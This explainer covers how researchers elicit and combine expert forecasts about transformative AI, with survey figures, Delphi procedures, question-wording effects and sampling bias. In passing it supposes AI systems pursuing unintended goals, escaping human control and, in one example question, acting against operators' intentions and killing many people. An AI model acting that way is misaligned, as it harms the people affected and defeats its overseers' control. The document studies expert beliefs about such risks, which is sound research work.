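# Expert Elicitation and Group Forecasting of Transformative AI Outcomes and Their Drivers

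## What experts are asked about transformative AI, and how a group answers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting judgements, often in the form of probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. Risk analysts use it when a decision cannot wait for data. Researchers studying artificial intelligence use it to ask when very capable systems will arrive, how likely those systems are to do great harm, and which factors will influence these outcomes. They question a panel (the group of experts in a given study) and then summarize the answers in a few numbers, which is how most readers see them.

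The common subject is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set the pattern for this definition in 2016 when he wrote of a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared his wording with three later definitions and found all four ambiguous. Allan Dafoe, for instance, had written of radical changes in welfare, wealth or power without specifying what counts as radical. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed distinguishing levels of change. Nuclear weapons permanently changed one domain, war, while electricity spread through the whole economy. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed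 the course of human life on nearly every measure, and the definition above belongs at that highest level.

Transformative AI need not resemble a human mind. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review whose prose was drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, uses AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Many studies ask about AGI or a similar concept, and the choice of term changes the dates experts give.

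### Why researchers ask for judgement

The obvious alternative is to count past cases. There have been two changes on the scale of the industrial revolution in about ten thousand years, the agricultural revolution and the industrial revolution itself, which makes another in any given decade look very unlikely. But economic historians also count smaller technological transformations. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce a list of five since 1770, from coal and steam to computers, or roughly one every fifty years. Someone who classes AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions therefore gets a much lower rate than someone who classes it with railways and computers, and counting cases can't settle which classification is right.

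Past cybercrime can partly anchor an estimate of the harm AI might do in that area, but there is no comparable record for AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found their experts more divided on risks of that second kind.

Trend lines look more promising because some are very regular. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. They also cite a measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take humans. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps faster towards the end. Extending these trends assumes that neither a plateau nor a breakthrough will interrupt them. The trends also measure only training inputs or test performance,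 so they don't show whether a given level of either would transform an economy or end in disaster.

Measurement of AI's ability to do AI research was improving, but people still disagreed about what the results implied. Some expected automated research to transform the economy, and others doubted it. METR (2025), the organisation behind the task-length measure, therefore worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of this kind, to survey 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. They asked for predictions of faster progress and its social effects under several hypothetical conditions.

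In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) treat expert opinion as one noisy forecasting method among several, alongside trends, comparisons with similar events and economic models. AI researchers know the technology and how it has progressed, but they may have no particular skill at forecasting and may know little about the politics and economics that also affect the outcome.

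### What researchers ask for

Studies ask experts for four different things, and a headline figure is easy to misread without knowing which one it answers.

The most familiar question put to experts is when transformative AI will arrive. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked, among other things, about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A date in this literature is therefore a probability tied to a year. Each respondent supplied three such pairs. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves of 1,714 people. The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047, which may differ from the year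 a typical respondent had in mind.

Researchers also ask experts how likely an outcome is. In the same survey, depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. Such a figure means little unless the reader knows how bad an outcome must be to count. Saeri and colleagues also asked about catastrophe, but with thresholds such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, and equivalents for less tangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. An expert could consistently think a catastrophe on that scale likely and extinction very unlikely.

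Researchers may instead ask about drivers, the factors that influence which AI future comes about, such as computing power, competition between developers or regulation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, panellists considered which factors will enable or block AGI. Grace and colleagues had earlier given respondents a list of five factors: researcher effort, the falling cost of computation, training data, funding and better algorithms. They asked how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of each. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, but that all five factors mattered substantially. Their estimates for each factor varied widely.

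Drivers are also used to build scenarios. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually made by combining driver states. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which deals with energy and climate, describes the usual steps of one such method: experts name the factors, list the possible states of each, judge how the states affect one another, and keep the combinations that are consistent. For AI, one factor might be relations between the leading countries, with "race" and "agreement" as its possible states, and another might be the cost of computing, which could keep falling or level off. A race combined with falling computing costs would be one scenario, and someone would still have to estimate its probability.

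Finally, researchers ask experts to rank risks. Saeri and colleagues had experts assess 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. Assuming nobody adds new safeguards, the experts gave the highest expected severity to dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. The top three all scored 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the fifth scored 3.44, so the panel barely distinguished the first risk from the fifth.

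### Four ways of asking a group

Researchers use four main families of methods to put such questions to many people at once. The most important difference here is how much each person learns about the others' views before giving a final answer.

In a one-off survey, each expert answers once, alone, and the researchers combine the answers afterwards. This costs little per person, which is how Grace and colleagues could reach thousands of people, and it records opinions before the group can influence them. But it captures little of the experts' reasoning. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, points out that surveys reveal what people think rather than why they think it. Answers from respondents who misread the question also stay in the data, alongside answers from those who spent a year on it.

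In a Delphi study, anonymous experts answer questions in repeated rounds. Between rounds they see a summary of the panel's answers, called feedback, and may then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. The feedback consisted of charts of the panel's ratings and the experts' written reasons, with names removed. The method is meant to help experts learn from one another's arguments and clear up misunderstandings without having to defer to the most eminent panellist.

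Forecasting tournaments also score their participants, who put probabilities on questions with fixed closing dates and precise criteria. The organisers reward those whose forecasts are closest to what happens. Platforms such as Metaculus run a permanent, open version. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, on criteria easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Scoring gives people a reason to be accurate on questions that resolve soon, but very little reason on questions about the end of the century, because nobody will collect the reward. The best-known tournament in this field, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, therefore also asked participants to try to persuade each other. After months of organised discussion, its superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about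 AI risk.

In a structured debate, organisers choose people with opposed views and have them search together for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of a larger question. One plausible crux is whether more data and computing power will be enough for present methods to reach AGI. A sceptic who came to believe this would have to expect AGI sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) describes a project in which 22 superforecasters and domain experts worked together intensively to find what drove their disagreement. Saeri and colleagues, whose panel stayed sharply divided over how much weight to put on catastrophe, suggest a related method, adversarial collaboration, as a next step. Structured debate examines disagreements in more depth than the other methods but involves far fewer people, so its results are better evidence of what a disagreement depends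 on than of what a profession believes.

### What the numbers mean

Nearly all the percentages above are subjective probabilities, which express a person's degree of belief in a claim as a number between 0 and 100%. They differ from measured frequencies, such as the share of days on which it rains in Oslo. Two people can look at the same evidence, make no arithmetic errors and still hold different subjective probabilities. Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated real-world frequencies.

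Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will occur. Testing this requires many resolved questions, so it is possible for weather and elections but not yet for the arrival of AGI, which Sarma and colleagues note is a one-time event with no resolved forecasts. Good calibration on short-term questions is some evidence of good judgement, but it is uncertain whether it carries over to unprecedented events over decades. Forecasting skill also involves more than calibration. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

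Suppose five experts put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, 80 divided by 5, or 16%. The spread is how far apart the answers are. The full range is 59 percentage points, but the middle three answers run only from 2% to 12%. If the most worried expert lowered their estimate from 60% to 20%, the mean would halve to 8% and the median would stay at 5%.

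*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to one question from the survey by Grace and colleagues, on the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among 1,321 respondents, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A minority with high estimates accounts for much of the gap, and a reader who sees only the median cannot tell that this minority exists.

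### Where agreement comes from

Two psychological effects complicate any method in which people see numbers before they answer. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number already seen, including one's own earlier answer. Conformity is the tendency to move toward the group's answer because others hold it, without new evidence or argument.

If the five experts see one another's answers and revise their own to 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, the median stays at 5%, the mean drops from 16% to 5%, and the range shrinks from 59 points to 4. Researchers call such a fall in spread between rounds convergence.

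Exactly the same final table could have come about in two ways. In the encouraging case, the expert at 60% discovers that she was answering for the whole century while her colleagues were answering for the next ten years, and the one at 1% reads about a type of accident he had never considered. Both correct themselves, and the second set of answers rests on more knowledge than the first. Alternatively, nobody learns anything. The expert at 60% sees on a chart that no one else's answer is close to hers, doubts herself and comes down to 7%, and the panel loses its only serious warning.

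The central difficulty of group elicitation is telling whether a panel's agreement reflects evidence, and anonymity only partly removes it. An anonymous expert need not fear a senior colleague's disapproval, but she can still see from the chart what most of the group thinks. Experts who answer a survey alone may still have read the same papers, trained in the same departments and absorbed the same assumptions, so that, as Avin warns, all their estimates could be flawed in the same way. To judge the agreement, an analyst needs at least the answers people gave before they saw anyone else's, and their reasons for changing them.

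## Choosing the experts and wording the question

Even when experts answer before seeing each other's forecasts, the results depend on whom researchers invite and how they word the question. Either choice can move the median date by decades.

### Whom to invite

There is no register of experts on transformative AI, so AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, selects them by publication. For the 2023 survey it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Outsiders can check such a list, and the organisers can't fill it with people they know. But this test leaves out people who study war, regulation or economic growth, and specialists worried about AI who don't publish machine learning research. It also misses a growing share of researchers at leading AI companies, who now publish less in these venues.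 Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, relays the organisers' view that this group is probably under-represented. In a separate expert panel, according to Portfolio, the median member expected much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. If company researchers share their bosses' expectations, leaving them out makes the survey's forecast dates later.

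Specialists in catastrophic risk have studied the question, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues list the results of a 2022 exercise in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 general experts on existential risk. The last two groups were too small to tell apart, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.49% to 10% and 1.9% to 14%. The superforecasters' interval, 0.10% to 0.75%, lies entirely below that of the existential risk experts. Inviting only the existential risk experts would have produced a median about twelve times higher than inviting only the superforecasters.

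The specialists may still be right. Grace and colleagues found that conference authors who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether studying the subject gives people reasons to worry or whether worried people are more likely to study it.

Forecasts can depend even on the conference where experts are recruited. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) approached randomly chosen attendees at two general AI conferences and one on human-level AI in the summer of 2018. Attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and narrower ranges, and the difference was statistically significant in a model that controlled for job, region and gender. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025; first published in 2016) reported an older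 survey that combined 170 answers from several groups, including highly cited AI authors and a Greek AI association. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that more than 40% of the answers came from participants in meetings on artificial general intelligence, who also gave the earliest dates. The overall median of 2040 therefore depended partly on how many people from each group replied.

In snowball referral, each expert suggests further experts. This can reach officials and company staff who publish little, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do, so the sample can over-represent whichever camp the organisers already know. Suppose one researcher in ten is very worried about AI. Worried researchers name another worried researcher half the time, and the rest name a worried one about one time in eighteen. If the organisers start from a workshop where everyone is worried,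 50% of the first round of referrals will be worried, 28% of the second and 18% of the third. If they start with researchers who are not worried, less than 6% of the first round will be.

Self-nomination, where anyone who sees the call may answer, favours people with strong feelings about the subject. In a survey summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Toby Walsh asked two groups of experts and online readers of an article about a poker-playing AI the same question about human-level machines. The expert groups gave median dates of 2065 and 2061, and the 548 readers gave 2039. The readers were not experts, so the gap combines the effects of volunteering and of knowing less about AI.

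### What a response rate can reveal

Every survey involves some self-selection, because people can ignore the invitation. Grace and colleagues reached 18,459 working email addresses in 2023 and received 2,778 responses (15%), compared with a 17% response rate in 2022. For the next round, in December 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%). According to Portfolio, it then removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed 1,580 responses.

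A low response rate biases a survey's average only if non-respondents would have answered differently, on average, from respondents. Let *r* be the response rate, *R* the average answer among respondents, and *N* the average that non-respondents would have given. The average for everyone invited is *rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*, so the survey's error is (1 − *r*)(*R* − *N*). At a 15% response rate, the error is 85% of the difference between the two groups' averages. Researchers cannot calculate this error because they know *r* and *R* but not *N*.

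The response rate alone therefore sets only very wide limits on how everyone contacted would have answered. In 2023, 47% of those who answered a general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave that outcome at least a 10% chance. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7%, if no non-respondent would have done the same, to 92%, if all of them would have.

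Narrowing those limits requires evidence about who did not respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods by its lead author, describes several precautions. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients wouldn't have known that extinction would come up. After a trial in which paid invitees responded at much higher rates, the organisers offered everyone $50. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few unworried people could have quit partway through in annoyance. The organisers also looked up non-respondents' backgrounds. Women took part at about two-thirds of the base rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also took part less often, but they expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher extinction estimates.

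A reader called lilly, commenting in January 2024, was unpersuaded by *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did.

The best reply in the *FAQ* is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. Committed worriers therefore cannot explain the 5% figure. This doesn't fully answer lilly, because a researcher who finds the subject silly may have thought little about it and also declined. In 2024 AI Impacts gave decliners a link to explain why, and only 12 people used it. A better test, which AI Impacts itself suggests, would be to pay some invitees far more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents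 answer differently.

### Every task or every occupation

Even with the same panel, the wording of a question can change the answer more than most changes of panel would. The 2047 date usually quoted from the 2023 survey is for high-level machine intelligence, which concerns every task. AI Impacts also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put that at 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks and the second milestone should therefore arrive at most slightly later than the first.

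The gap appears in every round. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. The figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth from Portfolio.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
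| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the occupation question produced later dates than the task question. They note that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents also had to forecast when four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have led them to give later dates.

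Later readers can also reinterpret the question. The survey explicitly told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, but Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a reading that would explain much of the gap between the dates. Headlines that give only one of the dates hide the problem. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that its headline date left out the occupation answers, and calls the omission biased.

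The organisers published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its estimate of 2042 is the newest in the series, but the answers were 21 months old at publication. The wording has stayed nearly the same, so the move from 2060 to 2042 is reasonable evidence that researchers' expectations have shifted. It is much weaker evidence that 2042 is right, since the same survey also produced an estimate of 2098.

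A looser definition can lead some experts to say the milestone has already been reached. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This is a much lower bar than outperforming people at every task, at lower cost. AI also progressed for nearly two years between the two surveys, so the definition cannot account for the whole difference.

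### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also tested two wordings of the question that should produce the same probability curve from anyone with a settled view. It asked a random half of respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. It asked the other half how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

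In the 2023 survey, the forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years (2040) among respondents who named years and after 34 years (2057) among those who named probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Sarma and colleagues estimate that question wording usually shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

Because people were assigned at random, the two halves are unlikely to have answered differently because they contained different kinds of people. The difference may arise because a cautious person hesitates to give a high probability to any of the three dates offered, while someone asked for the year with a 50% chance must name a year. Nobody has shown which format yields better forecasts. Forecasts moved earlier under both formats, since even the longer estimate of 34 years was shorter than the 37 years in the combined forecast from 2022.

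### Five scenarios in place of one target

Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to avoid a single all-or-nothing target by asking when AI could do a given share of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. They defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, but kept that term, and others such as AGI, out of the questionnaire. The questions had "narrow" versions, in which a collection of specialised systems could do the work between them, and "broad" versions, in which a single system had to be capable of it.

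Of the 406 people contacted, 164 gave complete responses. The table shows the median number of years from 2018 until each probability is reached, and how many respondents gave an answer that the researchers read as "never".

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 5 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 | 6 |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 8 |
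| 99% of tasks, narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 | 15 |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 30 | 50 | 100 | 15 |

On this evidence, much of the disagreement about when AI will "arrive" could be about the last few tasks. Raising the threshold for narrow systems from 90% to 99% of tasks doubled the median wait, from 25 years to 50, and more than doubled the number of respondents who said never. The researchers' definition puts the change that would transform society at 50% of tasks, which the median respondent expected as early as 2028. A survey that asks only about every task would miss that expectation. Requiring a single broad system added 7.5 years to the median at 90% of tasks and nothing at 99%, so these experts saw generality as a smaller obstacle than covering the last tasks.

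Respondents all saw the scenarios in the same order, from 50% upwards, so their early answers could have anchored later ones. All five questions also fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the format that produced earlier dates in AI Impacts' surveys. And "99% of tasks" is hard to judge because nobody has a list of every task people are paid to do.

### How the question changes the chance of disaster

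Respondents in 2023 each got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was about future AI advances in general, the second added a deadline of 100 years, and the third specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The share giving at least a 10% chance was 47% for the general question, 41% with the deadline and 51% with the specified cause.

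The deadline lowered the share, as it should. Naming a cause should have lowered it too, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could bring about such an outcome. Naming the cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But a different random group answered each version, so chance could account for some of a four-point difference.

The medians exaggerate that difference. They were 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about control. Many people answer in round numbers, so when the share at or above 10% passes half, the median jumps from one round number to the next. The median on the general question also doubled between surveys, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions together, the share giving at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%.

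Responses also depend on whether researchers ask for a probability at all. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance when asked and still think first of misinformation or job losses.

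### Numbers inside the question

A questionnaire can itself anchor people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates with no special expertise about the size of existential risks from AI. One version of the question first gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that these answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers to the ordinary question. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

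The special version changed two things at once. The lightning example gave respondents a small number to anchor on, and the "1 in X" form made tiny probabilities easy to write. In a box that asks for a percentage, 1 in 20 million is 0.000005%, which few people would think to type. The comparison does not show how much of the drop came from each change.

The comparison also doesn't show which set of answers was closer to what people believed. AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its results. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and few of them can have meant a minuscule number. AI Impacts knows of only one study that found the effect, and its participants were from the general public. These are good reasons not to divide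 the experts' estimates by a million, but they don't show that experts are unaffected, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a large sample of AI researchers.

Small changes of wording don't always affect the answers. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise safety research, it gave half the respondents an extra example, about bias in AI systems, which made no difference.

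### What a sound question must specify

The question "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" leaves each expert to decide what counts as a catastrophe. A usable version has to set a threshold, as Saeri and colleagues did for the top of their five-point severity scale. AI Impacts concedes that because its own question combines extinction with similar disempowerment, it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

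The question also needs a deadline, a cause and any conditions the expert should assume. Reports of the results can easily omit these conditions. For example, one AI Impacts question about extremely bad outcomes told experts to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. If an expert answers 10% but sees only a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, their overall estimate of an extremely bad outcome from them is 5%.

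A better version might be: "What is the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI system acting against its operators' intentions kills more than a million people within one year, if governments add no new safeguards?" If one expert answers 2% and another 20%, they probably disagree about how likely the event is rather than about what the question means. A question about capability should state which tasks count, whose performance the machine must match, at what cost, and whether the machine only has to be able to do the work or employers must be using it.

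The answer format should let respondents write "never" and enter very small probabilities, and the published report should include any reference odds they were shown. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, which catches misreadings that the question writers can't see. It also gives different versions of a question to random groups. When the versions produce different answers, readers need each result separately, because a single combined date such as 2047 hides a 17-year difference between the answers to two ways of asking the same thing.

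## How a Delphi study runs, round by round

Once researchers have a panel and a question, they must decide how the experts will learn from one another. Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher developed the Delphi method for this purpose at RAND, an American research organisation, early in the Cold War. The armed forces wanted to know how new technology would change warfare, but could not predict this reliably from theory or past trends. The method is named after the Greek oracle, though its inventors disliked the name because it suggested the occult.

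*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial. Seven experts took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated, over five questionnaires, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. The trial showed that a panel's estimates could converge, but not that they had become more accurate, because nobody ever learned the right answer.

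Doctors now often use Delphi studies to draw up clinical guidelines, where agreement is useful in itself because a hospital needs one protocol that its staff will follow. When a panel is making a forecast, its agreement is useful only if the forecast is close to the truth.

### From open answers to revised ratings

A classic Delphi begins with an open round, in which experts answer broad questions in their own words. This lets them raise ideas the organisers had not considered, instead of only judging a list the organisers wrote. A danger that only one expert has thought of usually enters the study in this round or not at all. Some researchers skip the open round and start from a list in the published literature, which saves the panel work but loses the chance to collect new ideas from the experts.

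The organisers, whom Delphi researchers call facilitators, then code the answers, merging duplicates and turning each distinct idea into a short item that everyone can rate, because written answers can't be averaged. This gives the facilitators a good deal of power. Suppose one expert writes that a company might hide a dangerous failure to protect its share price, and another that companies might skip tests to keep up with rivals. If the facilitators merge both into "commercial pressure", panellists can't later rate concealment as a much greater worry than haste. Facilitators can reduce this risk by having two people code the answers separately and by letting the panel correct the list.

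Next, each expert independently rates every item on a common scale. The number of times an idea came up in the open round is a poor measure of its importance, because people may leave out what seems obvious to them. When the subject is a date or a probability, experts give an estimate instead of a rating.

The facilitators then send everyone a summary, which typically gives the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) and may include written reasons. The summary omits names, which reduces the influence of eminent panellists and lets experts change their minds privately.

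The summary can hide extreme estimates. For the earlier panel of five, whose estimates of the probability of a catastrophe ran from 1% to 60%, it would give a median of 5% and an interquartile range of 2% to 12%. Panellists who see only those figures will not know that one expert said 60%. They can respond to her argument only if the facilitators also pass on the full range or her reasons.

Finally, the experts answer again, which lets them correct misreadings and use facts that only one panellist knew at the start. Facilitators often ask anyone far from the median to explain why, which can bring out valuable information. But explaining an unusual view takes extra work, which an expert short of time can avoid by moving closer to the group.

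### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance. This makes the workload predictable, but the study may end while people are still changing their minds. The alternatives are to stop when the panel agrees or when its answers stop changing.

Under a consensus rule, the researchers set a threshold for agreement and continue until the panel reaches it or they give up. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used such thresholds in *Governing rapid technological change*, but to describe results rather than to decide when to stop. They ran a policy Delphi, a variant that maps disagreement about policy, with European AI experts. They combined neighbouring points on a five-point scale, such as "likely" and "very likely", and called agreement high above 80%, medium above 70% and low above 60%. Their second round had 19 respondents, so one person could change the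 label. If 16 agreed, that would be 84% and count as high, while 15 would be 79% and count as medium.

Under a stability rule, the researchers stop when the distribution of answers barely changes between rounds, however divided the panel is. One common version counts the net number of people who have moved and stops when it falls below 15% of the panel. Suppose 20 experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and their answers fall into three bands:

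| Estimate | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 9 | 10 |
| 1% to 10% | 3 | 2 |
| Above 10% | 8 | 8 |

One band gained a person and another lost one. These changes add up to two, which is halved to avoid counting the same move twice, so the net change is one person in 20, or 5%. Under the stability rule, the study ends here, with the panel split into two camps. If the rule instead required 80% of the panel to be in one band, the study would need another round, and perhaps several more, and each would again show the eight worried experts that they were outnumbered.

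For questions about catastrophe, it is better to stop when answers are stable than to require consensus, because lasting disagreement can then count as a result. Stahl, Brooks and Hatzakis (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, reported a three-stage Delphi that ended without clear consensus. If they had set a consensus threshold, the study would have looked like a failure, even though its result may have accurately reflected views in the field.

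Stability also has weaknesses as a stopping rule. If one expert moves from the lowest band to the highest and another moves the opposite way, the totals stay the same and the rule does not detect the change. Researchers can catch this by tracking each expert's answers. It is harder to tell whether a panellist who repeats an answer has a settled opinion or is tired and wants to finish the questionnaire.

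Dropouts can distort either rule. If 14 of 20 panellists agree (70%) and three of the six dissenters leave, agreement rises to 14 of 17 (82%), which passes an 80% threshold without anyone changing their mind. In practice, about a fifth of the panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues did not finish. The safest comparison between rounds therefore uses only the people who answered both.

### A Delphi about forecasting AI

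Ross Gruetzemacher, who led the 2018 survey of conference attendees, also helped run a small Delphi on what researchers should study to forecast AI better. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives enough detail to show what happens at each step, including the steps that went badly.

The researchers invited 32 people, most of them with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. Six replied at first and nine more after a reminder. The panel of 15 had five academics, four people from industry, four from nonprofit organisations and two from governments. Five of the panellists had not published on the subject but had helped to build forecasting platforms such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events. All 17 people who did not take part had published on the subject. The panel therefore had proportionally more forecasting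 practitioners and fewer published authors than the invited group.

In the first round, experts answered four open questions about whether forecasting AI progress could be a well-defined research topic, which questions and methods deserved priority, and what others had neglected. Four facilitators then merged and paraphrased the answers into a list of research questions, grouped by theme, and a list of methods. They put the lists in a shared document, where panellists could comment anonymously. The facilitators made this stage optional so that people wouldn't drop out, and they received only two minor comments.

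In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. The table gives the average ratings for six of the research questions. Across all the questions, the averages were 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility.

| Research question | Importance | Feasibility | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How best to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 | 8 |
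| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 | 3.34 | 8 |
| Which targets matter for practical near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 | 11 |
| How to identify plausible paths to transformative AI | 4.20 | 2.83 | 9 |
| Which AI development scenarios are most probable | 4.11 | 2.86 | 9 |
| How effective long-term forecasting of AI can be | 4.10 | 2.13 | 9 |

The experts thought it important to work out where AI is heading and doubted that anyone could do it well. That contrast is large enough to take seriously, but the gaps between the top three questions are too small to rank them reliably. Ratings of the first question had a standard deviation (how far individual ratings typically lie from the average) of 0.74. With eight raters, the average has a standard error of about 0.26, nearly twice the gap between first place and third.

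The ratings added information to the open answers. Only about 15% of the first-round answers on methods favoured hybrids of statistics and human judgement, but hybrids then received the highest importance score of any method, 4.52. However, only six people rated them. Delphi itself scored 3.69, close to the average for methods, and forecasting tournaments scored 2.99, even though builders of forecasting platforms made up a third of the original panel.

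Panellists could have inferred what the group considered important from the order of the research questions, which partly reflected how many first-round answers had touched on each theme. But the two highest-rated questions came from the eighth and ninth themes on the list, so panellists cannot simply have followed the order when rating.

A clerical error left the question at the top of the list, about which forecasting targets matter most, off the second-round form, so nobody rated it. To keep participants from dropping out, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had let them skip items. Many did, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not tell why.

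The panel never saw its own ratings and had no chance to revise them. The study is therefore good evidence of what a dozen specialists considered worth doing in 2020, but it cannot show whether their opinions would have converged. Because a study can have "Delphi" in its title without repeating its questions, it is worth checking whether the experts answered the same question twice.

### Delphi without rounds

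A classic Delphi can take months, because everyone waits for the slowest panellist and then for the facilitators. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA funded work on a quicker version for tactical decisions. Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease published the result, real-time Delphi, in 2006.

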